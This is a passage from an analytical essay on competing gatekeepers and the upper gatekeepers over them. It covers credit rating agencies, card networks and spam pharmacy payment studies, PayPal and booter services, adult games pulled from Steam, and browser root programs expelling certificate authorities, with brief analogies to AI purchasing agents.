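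Becker and Milbourn also cite an opposing theory from Hörner (2002), that competition can strengthen reputations because customers can punish a bad one only if they have somewhere else to go. This is more plausible when the customers are the people the inspector might mislead. Bond issuers are unlikely to leave an agency for rating them too generously.

An agency with a valuable reputation may also be too strict, because investors blame it more for a rating that was too high than for one that was too low. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang examined corporate ratings after the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which put US agencies under more legal and regulatory pressure. The agencies gave lower ratings and more false warnings, and their downgrades became less informative. The change was strongest in industries where Fitch's market share was low and Moody's and S&P had the most reputation to protect. The added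 strictness did not make ratings more accurate, and it harmed sound borrowers, as false refusals harm people with legitimate requests.

### Disputes over the Fitch result

*Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) re-examined the effect of Fitch's market share. According to *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?* (Vu, Alsakka and ap Gwilym, 2021), the effect disappeared once Bae and colleagues controlled for unobserved industry effects and left out regulated firms. This objection is serious because Fitch's share varies only by industry and year, so anything else that attracted Fitch to an industry and raised ratings there would look like an effect of competition. Fitch was also particularly strong in finance and utilities, which are heavily regulated. However, Becker and Milbourn had already allowed for fixed differences between industries,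 and the effect grew slightly when they dropped financial firms from their bond sample.

Evidence from elsewhere leans towards the view that competition loosens ratings. Vu and colleagues cite a later Canadian study in which DBRS, a smaller agency, responded to S&P's growth with more favourable and less informative ratings. HKUST's *market power and credit ratings globally and japan* (2023) describes a study of many countries by Mingyi Hung, Shiheng Wang and colleagues, who found that the global agencies inflated their ratings more after losing market power. But in an experiment by Rabanal and Rud, which Vu and colleagues also cite, competition reduced the incentive to inflate ratings, partly because it lowered the fees agencies could charge. Competition therefore seems to loosen ratings in at least some markets, but the US evidence is too contested to establish how much it does so there.

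### When a lenient entrant made its rivals stricter

Vu and colleagues' own study covers government ratings in 132 countries from 2000 to 2016. They measured each agency's share of these ratings in each region and tested how it related to rivals' ratings the following year, adjusting for inflation, public debt, growth and other conditions. As with US companies, rivals' ratings were more lenient after Fitch's share grew. When Fitch's regional share rose by one standard deviation, later ratings were on average 1.6 notches higher from Moody's and one notch higher from S&P.

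The pattern was stronger among ratings that governments had paid for, which suggests that the agencies were trying to please their customers. Rating a government also brings in other business. Between 2000 and 2018, S&P rated 24 governments for the first time, which led to first ratings for 141 banks and companies.

DBRS's growth had the opposite effect. As its share of government ratings worldwide rose from 0.4% to 8.9%, the three larger agencies became stricter, even though DBRS's ratings were on average 0.3 notches higher than those of other agencies. Vu and colleagues think the larger agencies were trying to undermine the newcomer's credibility instead of matching its leniency. They could probably do this without losing much business because DBRS was still small. However, Vu and colleagues judged quality by the level of ratings, so the lower ratings were not necessarily more accurate.

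The larger agencies' strictness did not always have much effect either. At one point only DBRS rated Portugal investment grade. That one rating was enough for banks to use Portuguese government bonds as collateral at the European Central Bank, and for the central bank to buy the bonds under its purchase programme. The most lenient agency therefore decided whether the bonds were eligible.

Vu and colleagues also found that competition influenced ratings less after the United States and the European Union tightened their rules for agencies around 2010. This fits the idea that liability can offset the pressure to loosen standards. But the tighter rules may not have made government ratings more accurate, given what Dimitrov and colleagues found about corporate ratings.

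### A stricter entrant in insurance

Insurers also buy ratings, which customers use to judge whether an insurer will be able to pay their claims. For decades, A.M. Best was the only agency in this market. S&P entered in the late 1980s. It gave full ratings to only 25 US property and liability insurers in 1992, but to more than 250 by the end of the decade. Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips (2012), in *Information Effect of Entry Into Credit Ratings Market*, found that S&P required more financial strength than A.M. Best did for a similar rating.

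Their model explains why insurers would pay for a stricter inspector. Suppose A.M. Best gives the same grade to every insurer that scores between 60 and 80 for financial strength, and that insurers are spread evenly over this range. A buyer who sees the grade expects a score of 70. An insurer that scores 78 would therefore pay for a second rating from an agency whose equivalent grade starts at 75, because buyers would then expect about 77.5. A second agency whose grade also ran from 60 to 80 would give buyers no new information. Once the insurers above 75 have the stricter rating, those with only A.M. Best's grade would average 67.5, so alert buyers should trust them less than before.

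To test this, Doherty and colleagues used public data to estimate each insurer's chance of becoming insolvent within a year, and compared the two agencies' standards. They found that, as predicted, the insurers that bought a second rating from S&P were better than average for their A.M. Best grade. A.M. Best responded to its new rival by disclosing more information.

This is good evidence against the idea that entrants always loosen standards. But S&P already had a reputation from rating bonds. A new agency without one might find that nobody would pay for strict ratings, which may be why DBRS chose to be lenient. S&P's standards also applied only to the insurers that chose it, so a weak insurer could keep its A.M. Best grade and sell to anyone who didn't ask for a second rating.

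A.M. Best, the former monopolist, wasn't necessarily lax either. Much later, *Who monitors climate risk of financial institutions?* (Basten and Kartasheva, 2025) found that it assessed insurers' exposure to natural catastrophes more adequately than US regulators' capital standards did.

### Who pays, who relies on the result and who can check it

In all these markets, the inspected party usually pays the inspector, so who pays can't by itself explain why S&P was strict with insurers and apparently loosened for bond issuers. Who pays probably still matters, though. Becker and Milbourn point to research by Hong and Kacperczyk that found positive effects of competition among equity analysts, whose income comes indirectly from the investors who use their recommendations. Rating agencies once charged investors too. They switched to charging borrowers in the early 1970s, when cheap photocopying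 was making it easy for investors to share ratings without paying.

The position of the people who rely on the result seems to matter more. A company that buys insurance loses money if the insurer fails, but it can ask which agency awarded the grade and can choose another insurer. Brokers often won't recommend an insurer to such buyers if A.M. Best rates it below A−. Households care less, partly because state guarantee funds protect their policies. A strict rating is therefore worth most to insurers whose customers would bear the loss themselves. In New York, by contrast, a lenient garage's pass is legally as good as a strict one's, and the people who breathe the exhaust can't keep the car off the road. Bond investors are somewhere in between. They can refuse to buy, but many follow the letter grades because they don't know better or because regulations require it.

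Users of ratings can also decide how to combine them. Until July 2005, Lehman Brothers classified bonds in its index by the lower of the ratings from Moody's and S&P, so a bond counted as investment grade only if both agencies rated it so. Lehman then added Fitch and used the middle of the three ratings, which meant that any two agencies were enough. An investment-grade rating from Fitch now qualified a bond on which Moody's and S&P disagreed, although no agency had changed its standards.

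Leniency is also more tempting when it is hard to detect. Equity analysts make short-term predictions, so investors soon learn who was wrong, whereas a bond rating may take a decade or more to prove false. *Economic Consequences of Bias in Fair Value Accounting* (Aobdia, Kim and Stice, 2024) studied Korean agencies that estimate bond prices for financial institutions. When a new agency entered the market, the estimates became more biased upwards, especially for bonds that traded rarely or not at all, which had few market prices to check the estimates against. *Insurers and private credit* (Alternative Credit Investor, 2025) reports similar concern, though not measured evidence, that ratings in private credit (lending outside the public bond markets) may be "systemically inflated".

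On these points, a payment for stolen customer records resembles a dirty car more than a weak insurer. If someone later misuses the records, the people they describe will rarely be able to trace the harm to a particular payment, let alone to the agent that approved it.

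## Card networks and their banks: the spam pharmacy studies

Researchers can find out which bank a seller of counterfeit drugs or pirated software moves to after its old bank drops it. Anyone can order from these sellers, and the card records show which bank took the money, so researchers can track a seller by continuing to order from it. The New York figures do not show where drivers took their cars after a failed test.

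A card payment involves the buyer, the bank that issued the buyer's card, a network such as Visa or Mastercard, the seller's bank and the seller. The seller's bank, called the acquiring bank, provides the account through which the seller accepts cards. Many banks offer these accounts, so a seller that one bank turns away can apply to another. But these competing gatekeepers all depend on the same two networks, whose contracts let them fine a bank or expel it. The companies that issue websites' security certificates similarly all depend on a few web browsers.

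### Hosting, domain names and banks

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the point in the spam business where sellers had the fewest alternatives and the highest switching costs. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam sent between August and October 2010, and their software visited the domains that accounted for 98% of them. They picked out the sites selling drugs, imitation luxury goods and pirated software, and traced them to 45 sales programs by comparing the text and code of the pages. A sales program runs the online shop, takes the payment and arranges delivery, while independent spammers bring in customers for a commission of 30% to 50%. Thousands of websites can therefore depend on one program's bank.

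To identify the banks, the team attempted 120 purchases with prepaid Visa cards, whose issuer shared its transaction records. The purchases led to 76 authorised payments, which went through 13 acquiring banks. Three of those banks served the programs behind more than 95% of the spam. That figure measures advertising rather than sales. To calculate it, the team also assumed that all of a program's websites used the same bank, which held in the test purchases with two exceptions.

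| | Web hosting | Domain registrars | Acquiring banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest provider's share of the spam | Over 10% | Almost 40% | Over 60% |
| Alternatives | Thousands of companies and millions of hijacked computers | About 900 companies | Few willing banks (13 seen in use) |
| Cost of a replacement | From about $30 a month for a rented server | Often under $1 per domain | Setup fees, plus money the old bank may keep |
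| Time to replace | Available on demand | Short | Days or weeks |

Market share alone was a poor guide to which companies to target, because sellers could easily replace even heavily used registrars and hosts. Almost 40% of the spam led to domains registered with the Russian registrar NauNet, but if NauNet had suspended them, the sellers could have bought new ones elsewhere for less than a dollar each. Just 100 internet addresses hosted the sites behind more than 80% of the spam, but a seller could replace any of them on demand.

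Banks were scarce for a different reason. Few of the thousands that exist will knowingly accept what the industry calls "high-risk" business. Some middlemen place such sellers with a bank, but Levchenko and colleagues could not find one who would open an account in under five days.

They kept ordering for another four months. Many programs stayed with the same bank, and most of those that moved went to another bank already on the list. EvaPharmacy, for example, went from a Latvian bank to a Russian one. Within months, three of the largest programs left Azerigazbank, the Azerbaijani bank with the 60% share, for Bank Standard, also in Azerbaijan, and carried on selling. Bank Standard was the only new bank to appear. So the pool of willing banks was small, but no single bank was indispensable.

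Levchenko and colleagues doubted that pressure on the acquiring banks would work, because it would probably be slower than the sellers' search for new banks and the goods might not even be illegal in those banks' countries. They suggested that American card issuers instead refuse certain categories of payment to blacklisted acquiring banks, as they already did for some online gambling. A seller can choose its own bank but not its customers' banks, so each payment would have had to pass a second gate that the seller couldn't choose. A few undercover purchases would be enough to update the blacklist faster than sellers could open new accounts. However, an honest pharmacy with an account at a blacklisted bank would also lose its American customers.

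### Complaints to the card networks

In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 40 sales programs for over two years, 25 selling drugs and 15 selling software. They attempted 676 orders, and 30 banks processed the 429 that went through. All the orders used Visa, and only a small minority of the programs could accept Mastercard at any one time.

When a bank acted alone, its former customers usually moved to another bank. The Latvian bank DnB Nord closed almost all its accounts of this kind in February 2011. Around the same time, six of the biggest pharmacy programs moved together from Azerigazbank to Bank Standard, probably because they shared a payment company, and later in the year they used a third bank in the same city. Many middle-sized programs settled at the State Bank of Mauritius and two banks in Georgia, and some later moved to two large Chinese banks.

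A refusal did less harm to programs that had prepared for it. Mailien used one account at a time, and the researchers' orders failed while it was changing accounts. 33Drugs kept accounts at several banks, and over one half-year its payments went through four of them. If it lost one bank, it only had to send more orders to the others. This security required fees and effort in advance.

From late 2011, the owners of drug and software brands bypassed the banks and complained directly to the card networks. A brand owner would buy something from an offending website and report the purchase to the network, which traced the acquiring bank and told it to deal with the seller or face fines. Visa had recently raised those fines and begun requiring banks to have $100 million in equity capital before signing new high-risk online sellers. McCoy and colleagues obtained data on about 170 complaints against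 more than 25 programs. In all but a handful of cases, the seller's account disappeared within 30 days.

They then checked what each program did after one of its accounts fell out of use:

| Next successful order | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Same bank | 67 (36%) | 5 (10%) |
| Different bank | 84 (45%) | 33 (69%) |
| None | 34 (18%) | 10 (21%) |

McCoy and colleagues found these results encouraging because sellers that received complaints usually had to leave their bank. But whether they stopped selling matters more to the public, and sellers with complaints stopped at nearly the same rate as those without. Ten of the 48 accounts with complaints had no further sales, compared with about nine expected at the rate for accounts without complaints. In the earlier formula, d(1 − b), the share of refused business that gets through at a rival, was about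 0.69. Another 10% carried on at the same bank.

The complaints may well have done more than this. Banks had probably closed some of the 185 accounts for other reasons, so those accounts don't show what happens when accounts are left alone. The table also leaves out the sales programs lost while changing banks. On the other hand, some programs that appeared to have stopped may only have been refusing the researchers' orders.

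The totals also combine two very different campaigns. Among pharmacy accounts, 13% had no further successful orders after a complaint, compared with 18% of those that received no complaint. Among software accounts, the figures were 38% and 18%. Only 16 software accounts received complaints, so the percentages are rough, but the sellers' messages support the contrast. One program told its spammers in November 2011 that it was closing while it looked for a new way to take payments. Soon afterwards, someone on a Russian forum announced that all the software programs had closed.

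McCoy and colleagues attribute this to the persistence of one large software company, which complained about every program and then about every new account that a program opened. A bank that took on one of these sellers could expect a complaint within weeks, so even banks that specialised in risky clients had no reason to accept them. The complaints therefore made the lax banks stricter, whereas when one bank alone refused a seller, the seller had just moved to a lax bank. Complaints also hurt the pharmacy trade, where one spammer wrote that "Visa is burning us with napalm," even though the complaints there were less thorough and the trade was larger, more profitable and more sophisticated.

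Suppose, with invented figures, that a complaint closes each new account after 30 days and the seller needs 15 days to open another. A seller with one account at a time can then take cards on only two days out of three. A seller that staggers two accounts never has to stop, but it still loses money on closed accounts. Banks commonly hold back 10% of a risky seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days, and they may keep it if the account is closed for misconduct. These sellers can already pay fees of 10% or more, so losing the holdback could double what they pay to accept cards. For larger programs, the loss could exceed $1 million per bank.

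The card networks had better evidence than New York's motor vehicle department did. A brand owner can spend a few tens of dollars on a fake product and get a record of which bank took the payment.

### How the sellers fought back

Sellers soon tried to keep investigators from buying anything. Fourteen pharmacy programs telephoned customers before accepting an order, and some asked for a copy of a driving licence or credit card. Club-first, another pharmacy program, began to require a prescription from new customers, as legitimate pharmacies do, after its operator complained about test purchases. These measures also drove away real customers. One spammer whose program asked for photo identification said only about 10% of his orders were going through.

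Other sellers looked for gaps in the rules. Only a brand's owner could complain about its misuse, so two programs selling pirated software dropped the complaining company's products, continued to pirate other companies' products and kept their banks. Several pharmacies replaced Viagra with sildenafil citrate, the same drug under its generic name. The networks were acting for trademark owners, who could complain regardless of whether the pills were safe or anyone wanted the spam. An upper gatekeeper that acts only on complaints will protect those entitled to complain, and a seller may be able to satisfy them without becoming less harmful to others.

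Stricter rules also made pharmacy payments harder to identify. Each card payment carries a code for the type of business. In 2010, nearly 90% of the pharmacy payments had the right code, even though the sellers were breaking other rules. After Visa began to scrutinize the pharmacy codes more closely, sellers started posing as grocers and cosmetics shops, and by mid-2012 close to 70% of the payments had the wrong code. One software seller even took its payments through a car rental agency in Spain. Many banks closed these accounts as soon as they discovered the disguise, but a network that relied on the codes to find risky sellers had lost much of its ability to do so.

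The evasion later became a business. *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* (McCoy, 2016) describes payment companies that serve sellers of counterfeit electronics and luxury goods. These companies share blacklists of suspected investigators and try to filter out test purchases while letting real customers pay. Sellers of other counterfeits could therefore still take card payments after the pirated software programs collapsed.

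### When PayPal customers had to use Bitcoin

Some software sellers who lost their card accounts tried Bitcoin, without success. Bitcoin worked better for "booter" services, which let customers flood a website or another gamer's connection with traffic until it fails, for a few dollars a month. The security site KrebsOnSecurity (2015) attributed the booters' success partly to PayPal, which made them easy to pay.

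Researchers posed as customers, found the services' PayPal accounts and reported them to PayPal, which froze them. Across the 23 services they monitored in 2014, the share of time that PayPal was unavailable rose from about 20% to 63%. Seven services shut down, and most of the others turned to alternatives such as Bitcoin. Many customers did not want to switch. At a service that accepted only Bitcoin, 42 of 225 support requests were from people who wanted to pay with PayPal.

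The best evidence on what customers did comes from the leaked database of vDOS, one of the most successful of these services. Brunt, Pandey and McCoy (2017), in *Booted*, report that it earned over $597,000 and launched 915,000 attacks in two years. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2017), which reported their results in more detail, monthly PayPal income by August 2015 was $12,458, or 44%, below its average over the previous five months. Bitcoin income rose by $6,360, which offset about half of the loss.

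But far fewer than half of the customers seem to have followed. In *Undermining Cybercrime*, Pandey, Brunt and McCoy traced individual users in the same database and found that those who had paid through PayPal or similar services were unlikely to switch to Bitcoin. KrebsOnSecurity likewise says that only a small share switched and that most PayPal customers never came back. Some of the extra Bitcoin income probably came from new customers, or from a few who spent heavily.

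vDOS also found other companies that would process card payments. They brought in $18,167 in September 2015, but most closed its accounts quickly, probably once they learned what it sold, and by June 2016 this income was down to $1,700. Total monthly revenue fell from a peak of over $42,000 to just over $20,000. Attacks fell by about 40%, from almost 100,000 a month to almost 60,000. The data on attacks are incomplete, and other things may have contributed to the fall, but it is at least a measure of harm to victims and not only of damage to the business.

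An anonymous reader of KrebsOnSecurity disputed that vDOS's business had suffered. He claimed that its owners had received less than half of what customers paid through PayPal, because PayPal kept freezing accounts, so $20,000 in Bitcoin was worth more to them than $40,000 through PayPal. Even if he was right, the victims still gained, because customers gave up buying attacks.

Bitcoin may since have become a much better substitute. According to an FBI affidavit cited in Intel 471's *Will recent police action deter DDoS for hire services*, customers now usually pay for these attacks in cryptocurrency. PayPal's refusals worked because many customers found Bitcoin awkward, and that kind of protection weakens as people get used to the alternative. It would hardly work against a purchasing agent that can already pay either way.

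### Adult games on Steam and itch.io

The power over payments that closed the software programs can also keep lawful products off the market. In 2025, Steam, Valve's large online games shop, and its smaller rival itch.io removed or hid many adult games after pressure from payment companies. Most of the games were apparently legal.

The campaign began with Collective Shout, an organisation that opposes pornography. According to *Content moderation unfairly silences queer expression* (Lazar, 2026), an opinion piece in a student newspaper, the group wrote an open letter to payment companies including Visa, Mastercard and PayPal. The group objected to games that depicted rape, incest and child sexual abuse, and asked the companies to stop serving the shops as long as they sold such games.

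Steam then added a rule against content that might breach the standards of payment processors, card networks, banks or internet providers. PurePC's *Valve aktualizuje politykę treści dla dorosłych w dokumentacji Steamworks* reports that dozens of games disappeared within 24 hours. Most were sex simulators, some with incest themes, but other games from the same series stayed on sale. Gamewave's *Steam bannit les jeux adultes de l'accès anticipé, une décision qui divise* explains that Itch.io removed many games from its listings, although buyers with a direct link could still reach the pages. Lazar repeats a claim that the restrictions affected more than 20,000 games across the shops. If that is roughly right, the restrictions went far beyond the themes in the letter.

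Valve and Mastercard disagree about who was responsible. According to PC Gamer's *Remember when Mastercard pressured Steam to remove a bunch of NSFW games?*, Valve said that Mastercard had pressured it. Mastercard replied that it had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions on game shops, and that it allowed all lawful purchases. PC Gamer concludes that the demands came from the payment processors, which connect shops to the card networks. The processors cited Mastercard's rule 5.12.7, which covers "illegal or brand-damaging transactions". Both companies' statements can therefore be narrowly true. Mastercard wrote a vague rule backed by penalties, the processors interpreted it cautiously, and Valve wrote a rule that deferred to Mastercard and the processors. A developer who wanted to appeal would have had trouble finding a company that accepted responsibility for the decision.

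A second processor would not have helped Valve much, because Mastercard's rule applies to every processor that uses its network. If Valve had refused to remove the games, it would have put card payments for its whole catalogue at risk. The payment companies lost only the fees on a few games by refusing them, while PurePC mentions that they feared for their reputations and that online pornography has high rates of fraud and disputed charges. As with the captive clients in the worked example, the companies lost little by being strict, even when it was a mistake, since a wrongly refused shop could hardly take its other business elsewhere.

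A brand owner complaining about pirated software had to submit evidence of a particular purchase that infringed its own rights. Two software programs survived by using gaps this requirement left, but it also limited how many honest sellers a complaint could hurt. The "brand-damaging" standard applied here has no such limit. Lazar argues, with examples but no count, that queer games suffered most because people label them as adult content even when they are no more explicit than others.

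Developers had no good alternatives. The maker of *Heavy Hearts*, an adult game that was about 70% finished, told Gamewave that itch.io had accounted for around half of his sales. Steam had begun to refuse "early access", the sale of unfinished games, to games with explicit sexual content. Sites such as Patreon and SubscribeStar still accepted some of these projects, but the risk of a later ban was high. The pressure also reached ZOOM Platform, which sells older games. Gamewave's *GTA et Saints Row bientôt censurés ?* reports that one of ZOOM's payment providers told the shop that another company in the industry was worried about the shop's content. ZOOM said it had no plans to remove anything.

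Less than a year after Valve's statement, Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), wrote to the heads of Mastercard, Visa, PayPal and Stripe to warn that they could face investigation if they denied people services because of their political or religious views. The letters followed an executive order by President Trump that was mainly about the treatment of conservatives, and they were not meant to bring back the games. But PC Gamer thinks they could help game developers anyway, partly because another US regulator had listed adult entertainment among nine industries with restricted access to the largest banks.

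Ferguson also told Mastercard not to tolerate unlawful refusals by the companies that process payments on its network. The FTC was writing to the payment companies to keep customers from being shut out, after Collective Shout had written to them to get products removed. Both found it easier to press a few companies at the top than every bank, processor and shop that depends on them.

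## Web certificates: many issuers, few browsers

Before someone logs in to a bank's website, their browser has to check that the server belongs to the bank. It relies on a certificate, a small file in which an outside company vouches that a particular cryptographic key belongs to a particular web address. The companies that sell or give away certificates (certification authorities, or issuers) compete for website owners, much as acquiring banks compete for shops. But a certificate is useless if browsers reject it, and Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla (which makes Firefox) make that decision for most people on the web.

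### How a browser checks a website

The process begins before anyone visits the site.

1. The bank creates two matching keys, keeps the private one secret and asks an issuer to certify the public one.
2. The issuer checks that the applicant controls the web address, for example by asking it to post a particular file there. It then signs a certificate containing the address and the public key.
3. When a visitor arrives, the bank's server sends the certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key.
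4. The browser checks the address and the dates, then follows the signatures. An issuer usually signs customers' certificates with an intermediate key, which it has certified with a root key.
5. If the chain ends at a root certificate on the browser's own list, the browser opens an encrypted connection. Otherwise it shows a warning.

ITLDC's *When a Certificate Authority Loses Public Trust*, a hosting company's account of past failures, points out that any issuer on the browsers' list can certify almost any address unless a technical restriction prevents it. A bank may choose a careful issuer, but an impostor needs only one other issuer to make a mistake, and visitors will see nothing wrong. The least careful issuer therefore determines how safe every site is, so a site owner gains little by paying for careful checks. The visitors whose passwords are at risk don't choose the issuer.

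### DigiNotar and the rules that followed

In 2011, intruders broke into the Dutch issuer DigiNotar and created certificates for Google, Yahoo, Skype and others. Mozilla first reported more than 200 of them, and according to ITLDC a later investigation identified 531. Someone used a false Google certificate to intercept the Gmail traffic of people in Iran. DigiNotar had known about the break-in for weeks without telling the browser makers, who stopped trusting its certificates within days of finding out. Its customers, including the Dutch government, had almost no time to switch issuers, so Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands by a week at the government's request.

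Browser makers now run "root programs", which require issuers to follow rules on security, audits and incident reporting to stay on the browsers' lists. The CA/Browser Forum, where issuers and browser makers both vote, publishes baseline requirements that apply to every issuer, and each browser maker can add its own. Varian's analysis supports this kind of common minimum because it binds the laxest party.

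The issuers might well have set the minimum lower on their own. In 2019, most voters in the Forum opposed cutting a certificate's maximum life to about 13 months, which would limit how long a wrongly issued certificate could do damage. Apple imposed the limit by itself the following year, and issuers complied because few customers would want a certificate that failed on iPhones.

Public logs made mistakes easier to catch. An issuer submits each certificate to logs that anyone can read and receives signed timestamps as proof. Since 2018 Chrome has required this proof for new certificates. The requirement applies only to certificates from issuers on Chrome's default list (DeBlasio, *Change to Chrome's CT policy*, 2026). The logs don't prevent an issuer from certifying an impostor, but they let a bank discover a certificate that it never requested.

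A site owner can also publish a list of the issuers it permits, and since 2017 the baseline requirements have obliged every issuer to check for one. The owner is like the islander in Brooks's objection who builds a dyke around his own property, except that the owner's protection depends on every issuer respecting the list. The list prevents honest mistakes, but because browsers don't check it, it doesn't stop an intruder who controls an issuer's keys.

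### Expulsions from Symantec to eMudhra

In 2015 the logs revealed that staff at Symantec, then one of the largest issuers, had created test certificates for Google's address without Google's knowledge. Two years later, Google's engineers concluded that Symantec had let partner companies issue certificates without proper supervision. They estimated that at least 30,000 certificates were affected, which Symantec disputed. Google and Mozilla decided to phase out the old certificates gradually, because so many sites used them.

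Google dropped Entrust although there was no known attack. Ristić's newsletter *Entrust in Trouble* (2024), published a few hours before Google announced its decision, described persistent problems since 2020 that had already brought Entrust into conflict with Mozilla and other root programs. Google's announcement, *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024), cites six years of compliance failures and unmet promises to improve. Its 2025 announcement of the same title gives nearly the same reasons for dropping Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary.

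By 2026 an issuer could lose Chrome's trust because of how it organised its keys. Chrome's policy now calls for each root that vouches for websites to be used for nothing else. The Spanish issuer Firmaprofesional (2026) reported that seven intermediates under its root served other purposes, such as timestamps, and that none of them had issued a website certificate. But it had not answered three of Chrome's messages about its root program, though it had twice confirmed that it intended to comply with the program's policy. Even DigiCert, a much larger issuer, was due to have three roots removed from Chrome in July. DigiCert's *Google Chrome Root Removal* (2026) told customers that website certificates issued earlier would keep working until they expired.

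The Indian issuer eMudhra made a far more dangerous mistake. An issuer's private key should be a random number more than 100 digits long. Eight of eMudhra's intermediate keys were smaller than 256, and one was the number 4, according to Help Net Security's *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone* (2026). Anyone could work them out in under a second and forge a certificate for any website. A faulty script had created weak copies alongside the proper keys in April 2025, and staff picked the wrong ones because the labels were similar.

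An outside researcher noticed the weak keys on 17 October 2026 while checking a shared database of issuers. Chrome and Firefox blocked them that day, Apple two days later and Microsoft the day after that. Mozilla then removed the root above them and Google scheduled its removal from Chrome, so eMudhra's customers had to replace about 30,000 certificates.

| Issuer | Public announcement | Cut-off in Chrome | Time to move | What became of the issuer |
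|---|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar | Late August 2011 | Within days | Days | Bankrupt in September 2011 |
| Symantec | March 2017 | In stages, April to October 2018 | 13 to 19 months | Sold its certificate business to DigiCert |
| Entrust | 27 June 2024 | 11 November 2024, new certificates only | Four and a half months | Sold its public certificate business to Sectigo |
| Chunghwa Telecom, Netlock | 30 May 2025 | 31 July 2025, new certificates only | Two months | Lost Chrome's default trust for new certificates |
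| Firmaprofesional | July 2026 | 30 September 2026, new certificates only | Under three months | Now supplies certificates issued through DigiCert |
| eMudhra | 20 October 2026 | 27 October 2026, all certificates under the affected root | One week | Left the global website certificate business |

When the cut-off covered only new certificates, customers could keep using their old ones until they expired. This method relies on the logs' timestamps and makes expulsion much less disruptive than it was in 2011. It is too lenient when keys are stolen or guessable, because a forged certificate logged before the cut-off would stay trusted.

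### Why issuers did not drag standards down

Browser makers compete too, but they have less reason than issuers to loosen their standards, because an impostor can't choose which browser the victim uses, just as a spam pharmacy can't choose its customers' banks. A site owner wants a certificate that works for every visitor, so an issuer has to meet the standard of the strictest major browser. After Chrome's decision, Firmaprofesional resolved to ask the other browsers to remove its root as well.

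Browser makers can also credibly threaten to expel an issuer because issuers compete with one another. Google could tell Entrust's customers to pick "one of the many other CAs" (certification authorities), and a site can usually switch without losing its address or visitors. If there were only one issuer, a browser maker could not expel it without breaking most of the web. Symantec's customers needed well over a year to switch, which suggests that an issuer with a large share is much harder to discipline. The arrangement therefore depends on a contestable market of issuers as well as a small number of browsers.

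But each expulsion makes the market less contestable, because the remaining issuers take over the business. DigiCert took over Symantec's certificate business and now issues for Firmaprofesional. Sectigo acquired Entrust's, and eMudhra is offering its customers Sectigo certificates, according to The Free Press Journal's *eMudhra Apologises After Weak Keys Expose Eight Certificate Authorities* (2026). Sectigo had vouched for all eight of eMudhra's weak keys in May 2025. The Basque issuer Izenpe hired Entrust in 2023 to build its replacement system, and later asked browsers to wait another year before dropping its old root. Chrome phased the root out instead, and Izenpe moved its website certificates to an outside provider.

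Stricter rules may also drive out small issuers that have done nothing dangerous. Gulf News' *eMudhra to exit global website certificate business after security concerns* reports that eMudhra's chairman blamed its withdrawal partly on operating costs, regulatory obligations and rivals that give certificates away. He had an obvious reason not to dwell on the weak keys, but if certificates are free and compliance is expensive, a small issuer does have little reason to stay. Further exits would make the remaining issuers harder for browsers to expel.

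The threat of expulsion has less effect on a company that earns little from certificates. Certificates brought in 1% of eMudhra's revenue, according to Reuters' *eMudhra to exit global SSL/TLS certificate business after security flaws* (2026). Its shares still fell 40% in two days, so investors evidently feared for the rest of the business. Even a much larger penalty might not have stopped staff from confusing two similarly labelled keys. Browsers limited the damage because they could block the keys quickly once someone noticed them, but no one did notice for more than 17 months.

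During that time, nobody can be sure that the keys went unused. Singh, in *Eight eMudhra certificate authority keys compromised*, cites a report that no website certificates signed with the keys appeared in the public logs before Chrome blocked them. This is reassuring for Chrome users, because Chrome would have rejected an unlogged forgery. But software that doesn't check the logs could have accepted one, leaving no public trace of the forgery.

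A browser maker's decision also doesn't automatically protect the many programs that keep their own lists of trusted issuers. The disclosure site *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), set up by Mozilla's Dennis Jackson, warns that many of these programs ignore notices withdrawing a certificate and need a software update. ITLDC's examples include command-line tools, payment integrations and old copies of server software. An AI agent that contacts websites through such a program may still accept an issuer that every browser has rejected.

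The browsers' contribution to the improvement since 2011 is hard to estimate because there is no comparable web without them. Automation also made certificates cheaper and easier to replace, which would have helped anyway. But the 2019 vote suggests that the issuers would have moved more slowly if left alone, and Apple's response shows that a single browser maker could overrule them without driving them out of the market.

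### Google as issuer and judge

Google issues certificates through its subsidiary Google Trust Services and also decides whether Chrome accepts its competitors' certificates. When Google announced in 2020 that Chrome would have its own list of trusted issuers, ZDNet's *Chrome will soon have its own dedicated certificate root store* put the browser's market share at 60% to 65%. If Google removes an issuer from the list, some of that issuer's customers may switch to Google. A payment company with the same power over its rivals would face immediate suspicion.

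Chrome's policy leaves room for abuse. It requires an issuer to provide "value to Chrome end users that exceeds the risk" of keeping it, which is nearly as open-ended as Mastercard's rule on brand-damaging transactions. A commentator in Security Magazine complained that Google had dropped Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock without a thorough public explanation, though he trusted that it was acting in the public interest. Google's announcement mentioned publicly disclosed incident reports and described a pattern of failures, but it didn't describe the individual failures.

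There are some checks on Google. Issuers publish detailed incident reports on Mozilla's public bug tracker, so outsiders can examine much of the evidence. Mozilla was already in dispute with Entrust before Google acted, which makes it less likely that Google invented a case against a rival. Apple doesn't let Chrome use its own list of trusted issuers on iPhones, so Google's decisions don't apply there. Companies can also override Google's decisions on their own computers.

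Google's newest rule will also burden its own issuer. *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* says that from 15 March 2027 Chrome intends to reject certificates that depend on issuer keys of a widely used type, P-256. Infobae's *Chrome mostrará advertencia en páginas web con ciertos certificados de seguridad* (2026) reports an estimate that issuers using such keys signed 27.5% of the 629 million new certificates in November 2026. Google Trust Services is among the largest of these issuers, but Let's Encrypt, another issuer, is unaffected.

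This counts against the idea that Chrome's rules simply favour Google. But on 3 December, the same day as Chrome's announcement, Google Trust Services published its plan to move customers to other keys. Google says it contacted every affected issuer, but rivals may reasonably ask whether Google's own issuer had longer to prepare. Publishing when each issuer first heard of a new rule would be an easy way to answer them.

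### The dispute over European certificates

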